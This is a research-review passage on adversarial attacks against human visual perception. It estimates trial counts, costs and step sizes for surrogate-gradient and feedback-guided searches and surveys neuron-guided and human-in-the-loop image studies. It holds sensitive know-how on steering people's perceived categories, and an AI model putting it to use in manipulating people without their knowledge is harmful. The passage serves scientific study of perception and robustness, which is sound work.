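Most classifiers return the same scores every time they receive the same image. A person makes a choice, and may choose differently the next time. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, describe this with a standard model. Suppose a person has to say which of two images looks more like a cat. Each image has a fixed value $\ell$ for that question, plus noise that varies from trial to trial, and the person picks the image with the higher total. For a common type of noise, the probability of choosing image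 1 is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\ell_1-\ell_2)}} ,$$

where a larger $\gamma$ means less noise. A single answer is therefore like a hard label, but the share of answers over many trials gives a rough score.

The noise in pooled answers also includes differences between people. If 60% of a group's answers are "cat", everyone might be giving that answer 60% of the time, or 60% of the people might always give it. The difference matters for an attack on one person, though not for an attack on the group. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, two people gave the same answer about an image 81.3% of the time on average. Seventeen robust models that weren't used to make the images matched individual people's answers 67.3% of the time. A surrogate's match rate should therefore be compared with the rate of agreement between people, not with 100%.

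People also press the wrong key or stop paying attention. If a tenth of the answers are random, every measured difference shrinks by a tenth, and reaching the same relative precision takes about 23% more trials. Gaziv and colleagues corrected their results for each person's lapse rate, which restores the size of an effect but not the lost precision. Checking for inattention also uses trials. In the study of robust models' categories, 35 of each person's 203 trials were attention checks or repeats, and the experimenters excluded 4 of 64 people. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) excluded 154 of 400 online participants for doing badly on check trials.

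In a long attack, people would see hundreds of variants of one photograph. They might get tired, adapt to the pattern or remember what the original showed. Their answers would then drift for reasons unrelated to the perturbation, so the experimenter would have to keep mixing in unchanged images to detect the drift.

Small shifts in people's judgments are also harder to detect when the photograph is clear. If people call a picture of a dog a cat only 2% of the time, a small rise in the log-odds of "cat" hardly changes their answers. Detecting that rise takes about 13 times as many trials as it would if their answers were evenly split. Side-by-side comparisons avoid this problem.

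### The cost of measuring a change

Suppose people see two images separately and answer "cat" about half the time for each. With $n$ trials per image, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. Measuring a difference of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 5,000 trials per image. At two seconds a trial, that is 5.6 hours for the pair. Measuring a difference of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 200 trials per image, or 13 minutes in total.

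They also need fewer trials. If people prefer one image 52% of the time, as they did at the smallest perturbation budget in Veerabadran and colleagues' study, measuring that rate with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 trials instead of 10,000.

Two seconds is realistic for the trial itself. Most of the response times that Wei and colleagues recorded online were between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, after a cross that appeared for 0.3 seconds. The average time per answer is longer over a whole session. In the study of robust models' categories, a session of about 20 minutes produced 168 usable answers at $12 an hour, or about 7 seconds and 2.4 cents per answer. At that rate, the 10,000 trials would take 20 hours and cost about $240, and the 400 trials would take 48 minutes and cost less than $10. An answer costs about ten times as much as a query to the commercial image service that Ilyas and colleagues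 priced in 2018, but the number of answers is a much bigger obstacle than the price of each one.

#### Small steps

Score-based attacks such as P-RGF estimate slopes by changing the input slightly, which works poorly when people answer the queries. If the log-odds are roughly linear, halving the step halves the difference in answers and quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it.

Suppose an experimenter makes two versions of a 224 by 224 colour image, the size that Gaziv and colleagues used, by moving a distance of 10 forwards and backwards along some direction. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. If people's answers to the two versions differ by 0.10, measuring that difference takes 400 trials in total. With steps of length 1, it would take 40,000 trials, or 22 hours. With the step length from P-RGF's experiments, about 0.04 for this image size, it would take about 27 million trials,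 or more than 600 days without a break. Even then, the measurement would fail on an ordinary screen, because the step changes each pixel value by about 0.0001 and the screen can only show steps of about 0.004, so both versions would look exactly like the original.

#### What alignment is worth

For a single gradient estimate, a surrogate's direction with alignment $\alpha$ is about as good as $\alpha^2 D$ random queries, where $D$ is 150,528. The table applies this rule to several assumed alignments. It keeps the steps of length 10 and assumes that an alignment of 0.1 produces the difference of 0.10. The trial counts are those needed for a standard error of half the difference.

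| Assumed alignment α | Random queries it is worth | Difference in answers | Trials for the pair | Time at 2 seconds a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 (typical random direction) | 1 | 0.0026 | 602,000 | 334 hours |
| 0.01 | 15 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 22 hours |
| 0.05 | 376 | 0.05 | 1,600 | 53 minutes |
| 0.1 | 1,505 | 0.10 | 400 | 13 minutes |
| 0.2 | 6,021 | 0.20 | 100 | 3 minutes |

These calculated figures are not evidence, because no known experiment has measured how well a surrogate's gradient aligns with a person's, and the assumed sensitivity to a step of length 10 could be far off.

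The rule also assumes exact answers, so it understates how much a surrogate helps when answers are noisy. To match a surrogate with an alignment of 0.1, an attacker without one would need about 1,500 random directions. Measuring each direction equally well would take 602,000 trials, or about 900 million in total. Rougher measurements would reduce the total, but not enough to make searching pixel by pixel or in random directions feasible with people. An attacker therefore needs either a surrogate's gradient or a much smaller space to search.

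#### Large steps

GFCS, which tries a large step along a surrogate's gradient and keeps it if the target's loss rises, is better suited to human queries because it needs only a yes or no. An experimenter could show people the images made by stepping forward and backward along the gradient, ask which looks more like the target category, and keep the one most people choose. If people choose the better image 60% of the time, about 65 answers give a 95% chance that the majority picks it, but if they choose it only 52% of the time, this takes about 1,700 answers.

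Testing a finished perturbation takes even fewer answers. About six per image would measure the gap between the 60% target rate of Gaziv and colleagues and the 11% expected by chance, with a standard error of half the gap. Large steps leave fewer opportunities for correction, though, because three steps of length 10 in the same direction use up that study's entire perturbation budget.

### Experiments that used answers to choose images

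#### Searching with neurons

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex to search for images that made neurons there fire strongly. A generator network turned codes of 4,096 numbers into images. Each round showed the monkey 40 images, for 100 milliseconds each, and scored their codes by how strongly the chosen neuron or small group of neurons fired. The next round kept the ten best codes and added 30 new ones made by mixing and altering the existing codes. A search ran for up to 250 rounds, or 10,000 presentations, over one to three hours.

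Responses to the generated images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, with average increases of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the monkey. The researchers also kept showing a fixed set of reference images to check for adaptation. Responses to the reference images changed significantly in 15 experiments, but the average changes were much smaller.

This shows that feedback from a noisy biological target can guide a search through thousands of dimensions. The search did not use a surrogate's gradient, although the generator was trained to reconstruct images from the features of a classifier, AlexNet. It also started from random textures and had no perturbation budget. A neuron's firing rate is a graded score available several times a second, so an attacker would learn much less from the same number of presentations if each produced only one human choice.

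The choice of generator can decide whether such a search works. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran 154 pairs of searches to compare the earlier generator, which makes texture-like images, with BigGAN, which makes realistic objects. BigGAN's code has only 256 numbers, but its searches succeeded less often overall (55% compared with 74%). In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the texture generator succeeded in all ten searches and BigGAN in none. In posterior inferior temporal cortex, where neurons respond to more complex features, the two did about equally well. As in attacks on classifiers, a smaller space helps only if it contains changes the target responds to.

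#### Inception loops

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) built a surrogate from neural responses. They showed mice 5,000 natural images once each and another 100 images ten times each, while recording more than 2,000 neurons in each mouse's primary visual cortex. They trained a convolutional network overnight to predict the responses, then used gradient ascent on the network to design an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. Over the following days, they showed the mice these images while recording the same neurons.

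Across five mice, 569 of 750 neurons responded more strongly to these images than to images from a simpler linear model. The difference was significant for 228 neurons, while only ten responded significantly more strongly to the linear model's images. In one mouse, 114 of 150 neurons also responded more strongly to the designed images than to the best of 5,000 new natural images, cropped to match.

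An inception loop uses a surrogate and its gradient, which Ponce and colleagues did without, but it uses feedback only once. The inception-loop researchers did not use the responses to the designed images to correct the network and design better ones, though they suggest further rounds. They also did not restrict the designed images to small changes from a starting image. The method would be much harder to use with human choices, because each presentation gave the researchers thousands of neural responses.

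#### Gibbs sampling with people

Harrison and colleagues' method replaces the two-way choice with a slider, which can provide several bits of information per human trial instead of at most one. The slider changes one dimension of the image, and the person moves it to where the image best fits a description. The next trial starts from that image and changes another dimension.

In a test with colours, the slider method produced better matches to words such as "lavender" than two-way choices did, even after allowing for its longer trials. Averaging ten people's slider positions at each step improved the matches further.

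The experiment closest to an attack used StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces. The researchers reduced its latent space to the ten directions in which faces varied most, then asked people to make a face look more, for example, "serious" or "trustworthy". They ran 18 searches of 50 steps each and averaged five answers per step, for a total of 4,500 trials from 293 people. After one pass through the ten directions (50 trials per search), the searches had already produced faces that a separate group of 179 people rated as good matches.

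People's answers can therefore guide an image search at a reasonable cost when the space is small and the changes are easy to see. The method uses no classifier gradient, and its faces could vary widely. A slider could also run along a surrogate's gradient, from the backward step to the forward one, letting a person choose the step's direction and size. It is unknown whether people could use this slider consistently if its whole range lay within a small perturbation budget.

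#### Fitting networks to people's choices

Wei and colleagues combined model gradients with human feedback. They used pairs of classifiers to guide a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps. The gradients steered the image so that one classifier would label it a "3", for example, and the other a "7", producing digits that people might read either way. After exclusions, 246 people gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 images. The researchers also used data from a separate experiment, with 200,000 trials before exclusions, to train another network to predict whether people would see a digit at all.

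Training the classifiers on the group's answers made them about 20 percentage points more accurate at predicting people's choices on the ambiguous digits. Fitting a separate network to each person added about 5 points and improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people. This is good evidence that stable differences between people cause some of the disagreement in pooled answers.

The researchers then tested whether the fitted networks could change what people saw. In a laboratory experiment, 18 people each gave 500 answers, and a separate network learned from each person's answers. For each of 18 pairs of people, their two networks guided the diffusion model towards about 180 new digits that the two people should read differently. The share of images on which the pair split between the two intended digits rose by only about 3 percentage points compared with the first round. Among those splits,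 the share in which each person saw the digit intended for them rose by about 12 points.

This experiment comes closer to a surrogate-guided attack with feedback than the other three, and it shows that a few hundred answers can make a surrogate slightly better at predicting an individual. But the networks learned from the answers only once before making the new images. The experiment also generated new digits instead of altering a photograph, so it does not show whether feedback helps when the perturbation must stay small. A related study of ambiguous facial expressions, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), collected 22,450 answers from 66 people.

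#### The closest match to an attack on human perception

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, come close in another way, by combining a robust network's gradients with trial-by-trial human answers. They start from a photograph and alter it by gradient descent to change chosen features in a robust ResNet-50, trained with the same $\ell_2$ budget of 3 as the most effective network in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments. People then try to tell the changed image from the original, and their answers set the size of the next change. The system makes new images during the experiment, so it must generate each one within two or three seconds.

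The aim is to find the smallest change that people can notice in each direction. This resembles measuring a ray distance in a hard-label attack, except that the boundary is between "same" and "different" instead of between two categories. The answers adjust only the size of the change, while the network fixes the directions in advance. MAME shows that gradient-made images and human answers can be combined in real time, but it doesn't test whether the answers help find a better direction or change the category people see.

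*Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* (2024) used monkeys' choices to guide a search for altered images that the animals mistook for the effect of stimulating their brains. Each new round used altered versions of the images that had caused more of these mistakes. A search typically took five rounds and 1,000 to 5,000 presentations. MAME lacks this feedback step, but the monkey study aimed to imitate the effect of brain stimulation, not to change the category of an object.

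The table compares the main experiments with a surrogate-guided attack on human categories.

| Experiment | Source of answers | Model gradient makes the images | Answers guide later images | Small pixel budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponce and colleagues | Monkey neurons | No | Every round | No |
| Walker and colleagues | Mouse neurons | Yes | Once, by training the model | No |
| Harrison and colleagues | People | No | Every step | No |
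| Wei and colleagues | People | Yes | Once, by training the models | No |
| Kamao and colleagues | People | Yes | Every step, but only the size of the change | No fixed limit |
| Gaziv and colleagues | People | Yes | No | Yes |

No known study from 2025 or 2026 uses people's answers to correct a model's gradient while also keeping the change to a photograph within a small perturbation budget and testing whether the perceived category changes.

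### Where feedback might help most

Human answers are probably most useful where surrogates disagree. In the controversial-stimuli study, the majority answer of other participants predicted an individual's answer about 85% to 87% of the time, so a few answers would usually show which of the two models was right about an image. Each model was right only about half the time, so using the same model for every image would gain little. An attacker could instead use people's answers to choose a surrogate for each photograph. However, the controversial stimuli came from a generator, and robust models may disagree less about small changes to a photograph.

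Feedback can help less where the surrogate already works well. At a perturbation budget of 30, the robust network of Gaziv and colleagues steered 60% of answers to the target category, so feedback could improve only the other 40%. Feedback could improve more answers at smaller budgets, but each step then has a smaller effect, and measuring that effect takes more answers.

A small test would be affordable if the steps had large enough effects. A test with 50 photographs, ten side-by-side comparisons per photograph and 65 answers per comparison would need 32,500 answers. At 7 seconds and 2.4 cents each, these would take about 65 hours of participants' time and cost less than $800. If participants chose the better image only 52% of the time, the same test would need about 850,000 answers and cost about $20,000.

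The test would also need a second set of images made with the same surrogate and perturbation budget but without feedback. New people would have to judge both sets, because a search that keeps the best-scoring images will keep some that scored well by luck.
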